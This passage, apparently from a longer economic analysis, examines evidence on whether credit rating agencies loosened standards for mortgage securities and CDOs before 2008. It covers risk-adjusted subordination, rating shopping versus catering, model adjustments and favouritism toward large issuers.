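Judging the agencies by the defaults that followed would be unfair, since those defaults had not happened when the deals were rated. Ashcraft and his co-authors therefore built a forecast from information available at the time. They divided the deals into 14 half-year cohorts and estimated a new statistical model of default for each, using data that ended three months before the cohort began. For a loan in a deal from the first half of 2006, for example, they used a model based on data up to September 2005.

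The model estimates the chance that a loan will be in serious trouble a year later, usually because the borrower is at least 90 days behind. A deal's projected default rate is the average of these estimates across its loans, weighted by loan size. Ashcraft and colleagues kept the model simple and used only characteristics that the agencies also considered, to guard against hindsight about the crisis. The agencies' own models were more elaborate, so matching this model's predictions should have been fairly easy for them.

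The next step relates the AAA subordination of each deal, S (in percent), to its risk:

ln(1 + S) = effect of projected defaults + effect of other protection + effect of geographic concentration + quarter effect.

The other protection consists of bond insurance and excess spread. Geographic concentration matters because a regional slump does more damage to a pool of loans from one state. The quarter effect is what remains after accounting for these factors, and it shows whether that quarter's deals had thicker or thinner cushions than deals of the same measured risk at other times.

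Suppose that in late 2004 the typical pool had projected defaults of 5% and needed 17% subordination for its AAA bonds, while a pool with projected defaults of 8% needed 25%. If the typical pool in 2007 had projected defaults of 8% but only 17% subordination, the standard fell even though average subordination stayed the same.

Adjusted for risk, subordination rose between 2001 and the end of 2004, so the agencies were becoming stricter. It then fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals between the first quarter of 2005 and the second quarter of 2007. On a billion-dollar subprime pool of unchanged risk, a 13-point fall would turn $130 million of lower-ranked bonds into AAA bonds. Ashcraft and colleagues describe both falls as around half the sample average, but subprime subordination averaged 17.6% over the whole period, so the subprime fall seems closer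 to three-quarters of that average.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size, which depends on the model of risk. Early defaults were rising from one cohort to the next, house prices were growing more slowly, and a more complicated version of the default model showed similar trends. The fall also remains statistically significant after controlling separately for six loan characteristics, including the share of low-documentation loans. The estimate for Alt-A deals is less reliable because the adjustment explains only 20% to 30% of the variation in their subordination, compared with over half for subprime deals.

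A more basic limitation is that the model forecasts first-year defaults, while the safety of a AAA bond depends on losses over the life of the pool. If looser lending mainly made borrowers default sooner, the adjustment would exaggerate how much extra protection the later deals needed. But first-year defaults on the last cohorts were well above the projections, so the model doesn't seem to have overestimated the risk of those loans.

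To support their model of reputation, Mathis and colleagues also report that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA increased over the eight years before their 2009 article. The table seems to show the opposite. Subordination of 9.9% in 2001 means a AAA share of 90.1%, and the share had dropped to 80.3% by 2007. Both can be right if the agencies cut the AAA share by less than the worsening loans required. For example, if a constant standard would have cut the share from 90% to 70%, and the agencies cut it only to 80%, the raw share fell while the risk-adjusted share rose.

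Ashcraft's team found that standards tightened until 2004, so the two studies would still disagree about timing if the increase that Mathis and his co-authors found was steady. The earlier tightening matters for choosing between theories, and a single trend over eight years can hide it.

### Loans that nobody could check

Comparing different years always mixes the agencies' decisions with changes in the housing market. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore also compared deals issued in the same quarter. If ratings had used all the available information, nothing else known at the time should have helped predict which of two deals with the same subordination would do worse.

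Among deals with the same share of AAA and investment-grade bonds, when the projected default rate was 10% higher (5.5% instead of 5%, say), early defaults were 8% to 15% higher. In most years this simple forecast also predicted early defaults better than the two main subordination levels together. That looks bad for the agencies, which had more data and staff who could assess the lenders. But the comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was built to predict early defaults, while ratings are supposed to reflect the risk over a bond's whole life.

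Deals with many low-documentation loans had more early defaults, larger downgrades and higher cumulative losses than their projected default rates implied, even though the default model already counts such loans as riskier. The agencies seem to have made too little allowance for missing proof of income, even compared with their treatment of other visible risks such as low credit scores.

Some borrowers had a legitimate reason for taking a low-documentation loan, such as income from a new business or an expected bonus. Others used such loans to exaggerate their income. An agency that never saw the loan files couldn't tell the two groups apart.

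Ashcraft and colleagues found the same weakness in the ratings of low-documentation deals in every annual cohort from 2001 to 2007, including cohorts that performed well overall. This is hard to explain if unusually high fees during the boom made agencies careless, because the ratings should then have been suitable in 2001 and unsuitable in 2006. The loans were hard to judge in both years, which fits Skreta and Veldkamp's argument that ratings are most inflated for complex securities.

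The boom may have worsened the underperformance of low-documentation subprime deals, which was greater between early 2005 and mid-2007 than at other times. For Alt-A deals, the extra underperformance was not statistically significant, even though about 71% of Alt-A loans had low or no documentation.

A constant mistake also does more harm as the loans it affects become more common. Suppose every ten percentage points of low-documentation loans left a deal with one point too little subordination. The shortfall in the average subprime deal would then have grown from 2.5 points in 2001 to 4.6 points in 2006 without any change in the agencies' behaviour. This can't fully explain the fall in standards, because the fall remains after allowing for the share of such loans.

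The result also does not prove that issuers shopped for ratings. Published ratings rarely disagreed about the size of the AAA tranche. Unpublished ratings might have disagreed, and more deals could have had them as the boom went on, since the share of subprime deals with published ratings from all three main agencies fell from 60.5% in 2005 to 33.8% in 2007. But honest agencies that were too willing to believe borrowers would have made the same mistake.

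Interest-only loans, on which borrowers at first repay none of the principal, grew from 0.4% of the average Alt-A deal in 2001 to 62.3% in 2007. In a November 2009 draft, Ashcraft and colleagues treated them as another sign of complexity, because the agencies had little record of how such loans performed in a downturn. They reported that deals with many interest-only loans also did worse than their ratings implied, but in the 2010 version, only the result for low-documentation loans held up consistently. If unfamiliar loans had been the main problem, the result for interest-only loans should have been just as clear. The trouble may have had more to do with unverifiable information than with complexity in general.

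### Downgrades, prices and final losses

The agencies' later downgrades fell mostly on deals from the end of the boom. By August 2009, ratings on subprime and Alt-A securities issued before 2005 had changed little on average. Ratings on those issued from 2005 onwards had fallen by an average of three to ten notches, depending on the quarter of issue, with the largest falls for 2006 and 2007 deals. A three-notch cut takes a AAA bond to AA−, and a ten-notch cut takes it to BB+, which is junk. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that nearly a third of the structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 had been rated AAA.

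This pattern is weaker evidence of falling standards than it seems. People who bought houses in 2003 had seen years of rising prices before the slump and could often sell or refinance, while people who bought in 2006 couldn't. Bonds from 2006 would therefore have done worse than bonds from 2003 even if the agencies had applied the same standard to both. The comparison of subordination with the risks known in advance is much better evidence.

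Market prices show a similar difference between years. Ashcraft and colleagues cite indexes that track the cost of insuring subprime bonds against losses. At the end of October 2009, the index for AAA bonds from the second half of 2005 stood at about 80 cents on the dollar, while the indexes for those from the second half of 2006 and the first half of 2007 stood at 34 cents.

Ospina and Uhlig (2016), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, examined what mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had paid by the end of 2013. They covered the whole market for securities without a guarantee from a government-backed agency, and concluded that the AAA ones "did ok", with losses of under 6% on average. Their draft is marked very preliminary and the estimate changed between versions, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication. Even so, it is far below the loss of two-thirds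 that 34 cents would imply if taken as a forecast.

A bond can be downgraded drastically even if its investors lose only 6%, which is about what AAA investors lost in the first section's billion-dollar example when pool losses reached 20%. S&P ignores recoveries when it rates bonds, so a bond that is almost certain to lose a little of its principal deserves a very low S&P rating, even though its owners will get nearly all their money back.

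The average also combines good years with bad ones. If half of all AAA bonds came from good years and lost 1%, and the other half came from bad years and lost 11%, the average loss would be 6%, which would understate the losses of investors who bought in the bad years.

Prices fell much further than the average loss partly because nobody in 2009 knew how the slump would end. Buyers wanted a large discount for taking that risk, and some owners had to sell when few others had cash to buy. An index of bonds from the worst months of lending was also bound to do worse than an average over the whole market.

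Government action affected the final losses too. The Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates almost to zero in December 2008, which reduced the payments on many adjustable-rate mortgages. From 2009 the Treasury paid mortgage companies to ease loan terms for struggling borrowers, and the rescue of the banks probably prevented a deeper slump. The agencies couldn't have counted on these measures when they rated the bonds. AAA losses would probably have been higher without them, though we can't observe by how much.

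Whether a loss of this size makes the original ratings bad depends on what a rating should measure. Suppose such a slump had a 2% chance of happening, and AAA bonds would lose 6% in a slump and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is then only 0.12%. By Moody's standard, which allows for recoveries, that looks like a fairly small mistake. But a 2% chance of default is far too high for a AAA rating from S&P, and investors who thought a AAA mortgage bond was as safe as a AAA company also misjudged the risk.

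Ospina and Uhlig's work is therefore good evidence against the belief that AAA mortgage bonds became nearly worthless. It doesn't show that standards stayed the same, since an agency that goes from extremely to moderately cautious has still lowered its standards. It also leaves out the CDOs built from lower tranches, where even AAA investors could lose heavily.

### What the timing can show about motive

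Risk-adjusted standards fell in the years when the agencies were rating the most mortgage deals, as the models of reputation and booms predict. But standards got stricter between 2001 and 2004, even though the number of subprime deals in the sample more than quadrupled, so a theory in which more business alone makes agencies laxer does not fit those years.

A theory of reputation cycles can explain why standards tightened and then fell. The agencies may have been careful for a few years after Enron and then relaxed as the criticism faded. They may also have been careful while they expected the mortgage business to keep growing, as Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model would suggest. Both accounts are plausible, but such stories are easy to fit to the data afterwards. The regulatory licence explains the timing less well, because ratings already satisfied financial rules in the years when standards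 were tightening.

Slow learning would have produced much the same pattern. Many loans in the 2001 and 2002 deals went bad early, while few in the 2003 to 2005 deals did. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that an agency reacting with a long delay might become stricter after the earlier deals and more relaxed after the later ones, even if no one there considered fees. The delay would have to be very long, though, since standards remained loose until mid-2007 while early defaults on new loans were climbing.

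The agencies might also have deliberately disregarded the slowdown in house prices. They say their analysts try not to react to every turn in the economy because investors want stable ratings. Slower price growth accounts for about half of the measured fall in standards, and an agency that treated the slowdown as temporary wouldn't have required a larger cushion in response. However, Moody's own mortgage model based its forecasts partly on recent house prices, and the typical risky mortgage was expected to last only two or three years, which left little time to wait for a recovery.

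Most of the other half came from the loans themselves and from new evidence about which loans default. A mistaken forecast of house prices can't explain why the agencies asked for too little protection against risks that were already in their data. This is evidence against one version of the honest-error explanation, that the agencies did careful work and only the housing crash surprised them.

The agencies could still have been honest. An overworked analyst using an old model would have approved the same thin cushion against losses as an analyst who knew it was too thin and wanted the fee, and their deals would look identical in this data. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore call their results inconclusive about the role of incentives. Telling the two analysts apart would require evidence on whether agencies overrode their own models or favoured large issuers.

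## Whether collateralized debt obligations show shopping or catering

Researchers can check whether agencies overrode their own models when rating CDOs, because for hundreds of these deals they have obtained both the AAA share that an agency's model supported and the share that the agency granted. Comparing the two also helps to separate rating shopping, which can happen even if agencies keep to their standards, from rating catering, in which an agency loosens its standard to match a rival or please an issuer. Making issuers disclose hidden ratings would do little to stop catering.

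### The scale of the collapse

Benmelech and Dlugosz count 986 downgrades of structured securities by Moody's in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 between January and late September 2008. The last two figures add up to more than the 36,346 downgraded securities mentioned earlier because Moody's downgraded some securities more than once. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, during a wave of company failures, Moody's downgraded 30% of its corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches.

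Benmelech and Dlugosz also say that Moody's downgraded 6.7% of structured securities in 2008, which makes the episode look milder than 2002 was for companies. That percentage seems to be wrong. It is based on 442,908 securities having ratings at the start of the year, but they write that 111,988 were outstanding that January. With the smaller number, the share is about 26%.

CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities did the most damage to banks and insurers. They accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion in write-downs that financial firms had announced by early 2009. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) estimated that all investors together would eventually lose $420 billion on 727 CDOs worth $641 billion. That is about two-thirds of the money invested, whereas Ospina and Uhlig estimated losses of under 6% on AAA mortgage bonds. The CDOs had bought many of the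 thin lower tranches that protected those AAA bonds.

### Were bonds with one rating worse?

If issuers shopped among honest agencies, securities with fewer ratings should have performed worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for this pattern in 30,499 bonds that 534 CDOs held as collateral. Only 6% of the bonds had one rating, while 86% had two or three.

Among bonds of the same type and year, those with one rating were about six percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those with three. Bonds rated only by S&P did worst. The overall downgrade rates show the opposite pattern, at 13% for bonds with one rating, 16% for those with two and 22% for those with three. But only about a quarter of the single-rated bonds dated from 2006 and 2007, when lending was at its worst, compared with more than half of the bonds with two ratings.

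Benmelech and Dlugosz also describe an episode that looks like shopping. In December 2005 S&P tightened its criteria for CDOs and put tranches from 18 deals on watch for possible downgrades. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P, which had assumed in its model that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated. An analyst at the investment bank Nomura concluded that the issuers had picked S&P because it was lenient. That may well be true, but S&P dominated this part of the market, so many other deals probably had only its rating too.

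Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge that shopping can't explain the whole collapse if most of the bonds had at least two ratings. They add that a second rating may not protect investors much, since an issuer who can threaten to hire only one agency may get lenient treatment from both, which would be catering.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite for CDOs themselves. About 11% of the 2,790 CDOs in their sample, issued between 1997 and 2007, had a rating from Moody's or S&P but not both, and these deals did better than the rest. For deals rated by S&P but not Moody's, the odds of an S&P downgrade were about half those for deals rated by both. Deals rated by Moody's but not S&P showed no clear difference in downgrades once the researchers controlled for the yields investors had demanded.

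Griffin and colleagues also counted events of default, which occur when a CDO breaches conditions of its contract. These events are a useful check because they don't depend on an agency's later opinion. The odds of one were 28% as high for deals with one of the two ratings as for deals with both, or 37% after allowing for yields. The difference came from CDOs issued at the end of the boom. Among those issued up to 2005, deals with both ratings did about as well as the others or slightly better.

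Pure shopping doesn't easily explain why deals with two ratings did worse, but the deals that got a second rating weren't chosen at random. Griffin and colleagues estimate that having both ratings raised the price of a typical deal's AAA tranches by about $1.5 million, while a rating cost about $500,000. Banks may have tried harder to get both ratings for their weakest deals, or sold deals with both ratings to less sophisticated investors. Either could make these deals look worse even if the second agency rated them honestly.

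### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | Bonds held inside CDOs, with all grades of rating | CDO tranches first rated AAA |
| Meaning of "one rating" | A rating from only one of Moody's, S&P and Fitch | A rating from Moody's or S&P but not both, with or without Fitch |
| Sign of trouble | Downgrades | Downgrades and events of default |
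| Last ratings used | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Securities with one rating | Did worse | Did better |

The statistical method doesn't seem to matter much. Griffin and colleagues repeated their tests using Benmelech and Dlugosz's approach, and again using only CDOs backed by asset-backed securities. Deals with one rating still performed better than deals with more than one.

The type of security is a more likely reason. Of the 1,836 single-rated bonds in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, about three-quarters were RMBS and only 35 were CDO tranches. Their result therefore provides almost no evidence about how CDOs with one rating performed. Issuers could have shopped for ratings on mortgage bonds while agencies catered to the banks that arranged CDOs.

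Timing is the other possible explanation, because Benmelech and Dlugosz's ratings data end in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Bonds with one rating might just have been among the first to be downgraded. Tracking the same bonds until 2010 would show whether those with one rating were really worse.

A third study suggests that the type of security matters, but it isn't conclusive. Croce, Lugo and Faff, in *Rating Alignment, Rating Shopping and Reputation of Credit Rating Agencies*, examined 4,142 tranches of subprime RMBS and found harsher downgrades for the 330 that only Moody's or only S&P had rated. This agrees with Benmelech and Dlugosz's result for mortgage bonds. But the sample contains only tranches that an agency had downgraded or put on watch between June 2007 and January 2008, so it can't show whether single-rated tranches were more likely to get into trouble in the first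 place. The sample also ends as early as Benmelech and Dlugosz's data.

Croce and her co-authors also found that the two agencies agreed less after the crisis began, and that S&P, which had given the higher ratings, made the deeper cuts. They think the agencies had kept their ratings close together during the boom and became more independent once they feared for their reputations. But two agencies revising thousands of ratings at different speeds would also disagree more for a while. Their paper also cites older studies by Moody's that are somewhat better evidence of shopping. In these studies, Moody's estimated how it would have rated securities that had gone to its competitors. These hypothetical ratings differed more from the competitors' ratings than Moody's actual ratings did on securities that both had rated. Moody's had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals were lenient, though.

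### When the rating exceeded the model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) looked for catering more directly than by counting ratings. They compared S&P's ratings on 916 CDOs with the results of S&P's own model.

The model simulates how many of a CDO's assets might fail together and estimates a loss that the pool should exceed only in extremely rare cases. Fitch, for example, capped that probability at 0.08% for a seven-year AAA rating. If the estimated loss is 30% of the pool, the AAA tranche can be at most 70% of the deal. Griffin and Tang use the term "adjustment" for any difference between this maximum and the AAA share actually granted.

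An earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), reports that the average AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model supported, and that 84% of the adjustments were upward. A simple simulation imitated the model quite well, with a correlation of 0.82 between their results. The correlation between the model's AAA shares and those the agency granted was only 0.49.

The riskiest CDOs received the most AAA rating beyond what the model supported. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA shares, the model supported 42.6% on average and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the agency granted 85.3%, almost exactly what the model supported. Pools of very different quality therefore had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

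Some of the adjustments could have been legitimate, because the agency also ran a cash-flow analysis that could give a deal credit for excess spread. CDOs with riskier assets usually have more excess spread, so they might deserve larger adjustments. But according to Griffin and colleagues, Griffin and Tang's published study found that neither excess spread nor the quality of the CDO's manager explained the adjustments. The draft also reports that insurance and backup sources of cash didn't explain them.

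The adjustments grew from 2004 to 2007, and CDOs with larger ones later suffered deeper downgrades. The agencies also loosened their standards for mortgage bonds from early 2005, so they were becoming more lenient about both the bonds and the CDOs that held them.

In their draft, Griffin and Tang found another departure from the agency's stated rules. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued between 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA. In April 2007 most new deals suddenly began to comply. The lapse added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share and had gone on for a decade, so it can't explain why ratings got worse in the boom. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the lapse or the adjustments, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion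 less when sold.

A single agency's adjustments, however, can't show that it was responding to competition. It might have been generous for its own reasons, or have thought its model was too strict.

### Two agencies and one tranche

Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions that both Moody's and S&P had used for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57%. When put through the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA shares that differed by an average of six percentage points of the deal. Yet in the larger sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, their ratings matched for 96% of the money involved.

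Suppose S&P's model supports a AAA rating for 70% of a deal and Moody's model supports one for 80%. If both agencies stick to their models, the issuer can sell 70% of the deal with two AAA ratings, or drop S&P and sell 80% with only Moody's. If S&P caters to the issuer, it might approve close to 80% to avoid losing the business.

The figures look more like catering than shopping. For every 10 points by which Moody's model was more generous than S&P's, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points larger. When S&P's model was more generous, Moody's adjustment was 3.5 points larger for every 10 points of difference. Griffin and colleagues point out that S&P's assumptions were somewhat stricter on average, so it had more reason to adjust.

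This comparison could mislead because any error in the researchers' version of S&P's model affects both S&P's adjustment and its gap with Moody's. The two could therefore rise together even if S&P ignored Moody's. The 7-point estimate controls for S&P's measure of the pool's risk, which should remove much of the problem. Without that control, the estimate is about 9 to 11 points.

This could happen without the agencies speaking to each other, because the bank arranging the deal talked to both and could tell one what the other had indicated. The bank could also threaten to take the deal to another agency. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team rating these CDOs, told the commission investigating the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings. That banker was shopping, but such threats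 also push agencies to cater, so the two practices are hard to separate completely.

S&P's AAA shares also tended to fall below its model when Moody's was stricter. If S&P had stretched its standards only under pressure, it should have ignored Moody's in those cases. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed deals around Moody's model. If Moody's would allow a AAA tranche of only 80%, the bank asked both agencies to rate a tranche of about that size, even if S&P would have accepted 85%. Actual AAA shares were indeed closer to Moody's model, by about two percentage points on average. But S&P may also have used information outside its model that led it to conclusions similar to Moody's.

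The later downgrades help somewhat in choosing between these readings. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the increase was between 32% and 42%. If S&P had good private reasons for its adjustments, the adjusted deals shouldn't have done worse than others. Where S&P had originally considered the assets riskier than Moody's did, it generally made the deeper cuts later, though this result weakens in one version of the test.

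Downgrades are an imperfect measure of whether the original judgement was sound. If the analysts who monitored existing deals went back to the model during the crisis, they would have cut the ratings of adjusted deals most, whatever the reason for the adjustments. Even so, an agency that believed in those reasons should have kept giving them some weight.

### How far was it expertise?

The agencies had always said that models alone didn't decide their ratings. Fitch wrote in 2006 that ratings came from a committee and were "not simply model output". Moody's said much the same. A committee might know that a manager had a poor record or that a legal document left investors exposed, so a good analyst should sometimes overrule the model.

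This is a reasonable defence of judgement in general, but a CDO's senior tranche is so sensitive to errors about correlation that a committee doubting the model should have required a thicker cushion than the model implied. The committees mostly allowed a thinner one, and did so most where the modelled risk was greatest. If they thought the model was consistently too harsh, they could have changed it.

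Learning from a competitor can also be a form of expertise. An honest analyst who hears that an equally capable rival sees less risk should probably become a little more optimistic, and should become more pessimistic on hearing that the rival sees more. S&P's adjustments went in both directions, which is the best evidence for this defence. Moody's showed no reliable tendency to become stricter when S&P was stricter, although the difference between its responses to a stricter and a more lenient S&P is statistically clear in only some tests. Even if the agencies were honestly learning from each other, investors who paid extra for two ratings weren't getting two independent opinions.

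Differences within a single agency are harder to explain by expertise. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions of the department that rated new deals with those of the department that monitored them afterwards. The two used the same model but had different financial incentives. The department rating new deals made more favourable assumptions, and neither changes in the pools nor the time between the two assessments explained the difference. CDOs given more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. If the department rating new deals had used the monitoring department's procedures, about one CDO in five would have had a AAA tranche that failed the agency's main test.

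Some adjustments may still have been good judgement, but averages can't show which ones. Checking would require a record of why each committee departed from its model. Griffin and Tang found that the agencies didn't document these adjustments, and knew of no industry name for them.

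## Whether large issuers got better ratings, and what the agencies knew

If the agencies had only misjudged house prices, their largest customers should not have received better ratings than other issuers. Researchers have examined the ratings for signs of such favouritism, and investigators have searched the agencies' internal emails and memos for it.

### Large and small issuers

He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared securities sold by large and small issuers. They collected more than 85,000 tranches of mortgage deals sold between 2000 and 2006 without a guarantee from a government-backed agency. Each year, they ranked issuers by the number of deals sold and classed the top 10% as large.

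The five biggest issuers sold 39% of the deals in 2006, an average of about 8% each. A single $1 million fee was a trivial part of Moody's revenue. But an agency that refused to approve a large AAA tranche for Countrywide, the biggest issuer that year, risked more than one fee, because Countrywide could take dozens of later deals elsewhere.

In 2000, AAA bonds made up just over 96% of the median deal for both large and small issuers. The share then fell for both as the market grew, but it fell further for small issuers. By 2006 the gap had reached about 10 percentage points, which on a billion-dollar deal means an extra $100 million of AAA bonds for the large issuer.

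He and his co-authors doubt that small issuers were simply selling riskier loans. They write that all five of the biggest issuers of 2006 failed in the crisis. This argument is weak because a company can fail from borrowing too much or keeping its worst loans, whatever the quality of the loans it sold. The claim is also not quite accurate, since the finance arm of General Motors, one of the five, survived with government help.

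Bond prices are better evidence. He and colleagues tracked the median price of AAA tranches from the month of issue until April 2009. Among tranches issued from 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers had fallen by 15 percentage points more than those from small ones. The difference was concentrated in these boom years, as the models of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro and of Bolton and colleagues predict. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, a later version of the study, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) report that large issuers' tranches from the boom also paid higher yields from the start, both at AAA and below. Investors therefore seem to have noticed some extra risk that the ratings didn't show.

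Ashcraft and colleagues criticised a 2009 version of this research because it couldn't control for the structure of the deals or the mortgages behind them. That is a serious problem for the comparison of AAA shares. In the 2010 paper, He and colleagues respond that they found similar patterns in a longer study after controlling for the visible risk and diversification of the collateral. The published article, He, Qian and Strahan (2012), mostly uses a different method. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) describes it as relying on investors' own valuations of the bonds instead of comparing ratings with a large set of risk measures.

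This partly answers the criticism. Two AAA bonds are supposed to be about equally safe whatever loans are behind them, so if one group was predictably riskier, the agencies failed to account for some of the risk. But that could have been an honest mistake. As shown earlier, the agencies underestimated the risk of low-documentation loans in every year from 2001 to 2007. If large issuers sold more of these loans, their AAA bonds would have done worse even if analysts had ignored who the client was.

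Price quotes from April 2009 also have problems. They came from securities dealers when few people were buying, and they were more often available for large tranches. By then Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, two of the big issuers, were no longer independent dealers willing to trade the bonds they had sold. Buyers may have wanted a larger discount on bonds that had lost their usual dealer, which would have lowered the prices of some large issuers' bonds even if the mortgages were no worse. This can't explain the higher yields when the bonds were issued, because both firms were still in business then.

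### Two agencies and the same client

Efing and Hau avoid some of these difficulties by comparing how different agencies treated the same issuer. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America brought S&P $157 billion of securities to rate but Fitch only $89 billion. Royal Bank of Scotland brought each $164 billion. If agencies favour their best clients, S&P should have been more generous than Fitch to Bank of America, but not to Royal Bank of Scotland. An issuer's skill or good name can't explain such a difference, because it should impress both agencies.

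Efing and Hau measured how much business an agency did with an issuer by adding up the securities it rated for that issuer from six months before a deal to six months after it. To score a deal's ratings as a whole, they estimated how much extra yield investors usually demanded for each rating compared with AAA. They then averaged these yields across the deal's tranches, weighted by tranche size, so a low score means generous ratings.

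In the example below, the yields are their estimates, but the deal is invented.

| Rating | Extra yield over AAA (percentage points) | Share of the deal, first agency | Share of the deal, second agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 88% | 90% |
| A | 0.26 | 6% | 6% |
| BBB | 0.78 | 4% | 3% |
| Below BBB− | 2.61 | 2% | 1% |
| **Score for the deal** | | **0.099** | **0.065** |

The second agency's score is about a third lower. Most of the difference comes from the 1% of the deal that it didn't rate as junk, so the score is much more sensitive to the lowest tranches than to the size of the AAA tranche. CDOs bought those lower tranches in bulk.

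The main sample contains 672 deals and 1,404 scores, about two agencies per deal. Efing and Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business, after controlling for the deal's insurance and other protection, the number of tranches, the type and country of the loans, and the share of loans at least 90 days late nine months after the sale. When the shared business was about four times as large (one standard deviation on their logarithmic scale), the logarithm of the score was 0.41 lower. Efing and Hau report this as a 41% drop, but as an ordinary percentage it is closer to 34%, or about the difference between the two agencies in the table.

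By the same conversion, quadrupling the shared business lowered the score by about 22% in ordinary years and about 49% during the boom of 2004 to 2006. The effect was also larger for complicated deals, at roughly 10% for a deal with two tranches and 60% for one with ten. This agrees with the theory that agencies are most lenient when deals are hardest for outsiders to check. But an agency rating ten tranches also has more opportunities to be generous, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with how hard the deals are to check.

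All three agencies favoured their best clients, S&P and Fitch somewhat more than Moody's. The effect seemed stronger for mortgage securities than for others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The survival of S&P's ratings outside housing through the crisis, which Deven Sharma cited, doesn't prove that S&P had treated all its clients alike, because a slightly generous rating may do no visible harm if the loans behind it perform well.

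A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The next table shows the average AAA subordination for all of an agency's deals and for deals from the 5% of issuers who brought it the most business. It also shows how many of the loans were seriously late, for the smaller number of deals with that data.

| Agency | AAA subordination, all deals | AAA subordination, top clients | Late loans, all deals | Late loans, top clients |
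|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 24.5% | 1.24% | 1.55% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 26.9% | 1.60% | 2.19% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 16.8% | 1.58% | 2.03% |

The top clients' deals had thinner cushions against losses and less insurance, even though more of their loans were late. These averages mix different kinds of securities from different years, so the gaps are too crude to estimate favouritism. But they make it hard to argue that the top clients got better ratings because they had better loans.

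The results may not apply to American subprime mortgages, because 620 of the 672 deals were European. Efing and Hau found a similar effect in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, chosen to resemble the sample that He and his co-authors used, but about 80% of the observations lacked at least one of the measures of risk. The evidence about the American market therefore has weaker controls than the mostly European evidence.

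The second problem is that the cause could run the other way. Suppose Fitch's model happens to produce generous ratings for a certain type of British mortgage. A bank that sells such mortgages will hire Fitch more often, so one of Fitch's best clients will get its most generous ratings. This could happen through ratings shopping among honest agencies, even if nobody at Fitch knows or cares how much business the bank brings. Efing and Hau got similar results when they counted only the business that came after a deal, but that doesn't rule out shopping, because a generous rating might be why the issuer came back.

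Issuers gave more business to the agencies that rated them generously. Whatever started this pattern, agencies that noticed it had a reason to become more generous. The pattern could have come from honest disagreement among agencies about particular deals, if issuers then chose the more optimistic agency. An honest mistake about house prices can't explain it, because the mistake would have affected all the deals.

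### Payments for other services

A study from India comes closer to isolating the effect of money, because several agencies may rate the same debt when only one of them has sold the company services other than ratings. According to *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, Indian regulators began in 2010 to require rating agencies to disclose whether they sold such services to the companies they rated. Some agencies also voluntarily published the amounts.

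Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that when a company paid an agency for services other than ratings, that agency rated the company higher than agencies without such income did. The average difference was 0.3 notches, equivalent to rating three companies in ten one notch higher. The difference was larger when the company had paid more.

Baghai and Becker found that companies that paid their rating agency for other services defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, and the difference grew with the amount paid. This is difficult to explain by anything reassuring the agency might have learned as a company's consultant, because such information should have justified its higher ratings. The payments could still have been a sign of something else, such as a plan to borrow heavily, but an agency that knew the company well should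 have taken this into account.

The Indian study covers companies, not pools of mortgages, and 0.3 notches is far too small to explain ten-notch downgrades. But it does show that agencies can respond to a client's spending even when the client pays the same kind of rating fee as everyone else. In structured finance, advice and rating were harder to separate, because the agency's early guidance on how to get a AAA rating was part of what the issuer was buying. Baghai and Becker suggest that companies could publish what they pay rating agencies, as they already do for accountants, so that outsiders could see which ratings to distrust.

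A bank's structured-finance business may also have affected the ratings of the bank itself. Efing and Hau cite a 2013 study by Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, which found that agencies gave better corporate ratings to banks that brought them more securitisation business. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, an agency's corporate business helps keep its mortgage ratings honest. The bank study suggests that, conversely, mortgage business can weaken an agency's independence when it rates companies.

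### Competition and the price of a bad rating

Becker and Milbourn studied how corporate ratings changed as Fitch won business from Moody's and S&P. Ashcraft and colleagues summarise the study as finding that Fitch's arrival lowered the quality of ratings as well as raising their level. Higher ratings alone would not have shown a decline in quality, because the two older agencies might previously have been too strict.

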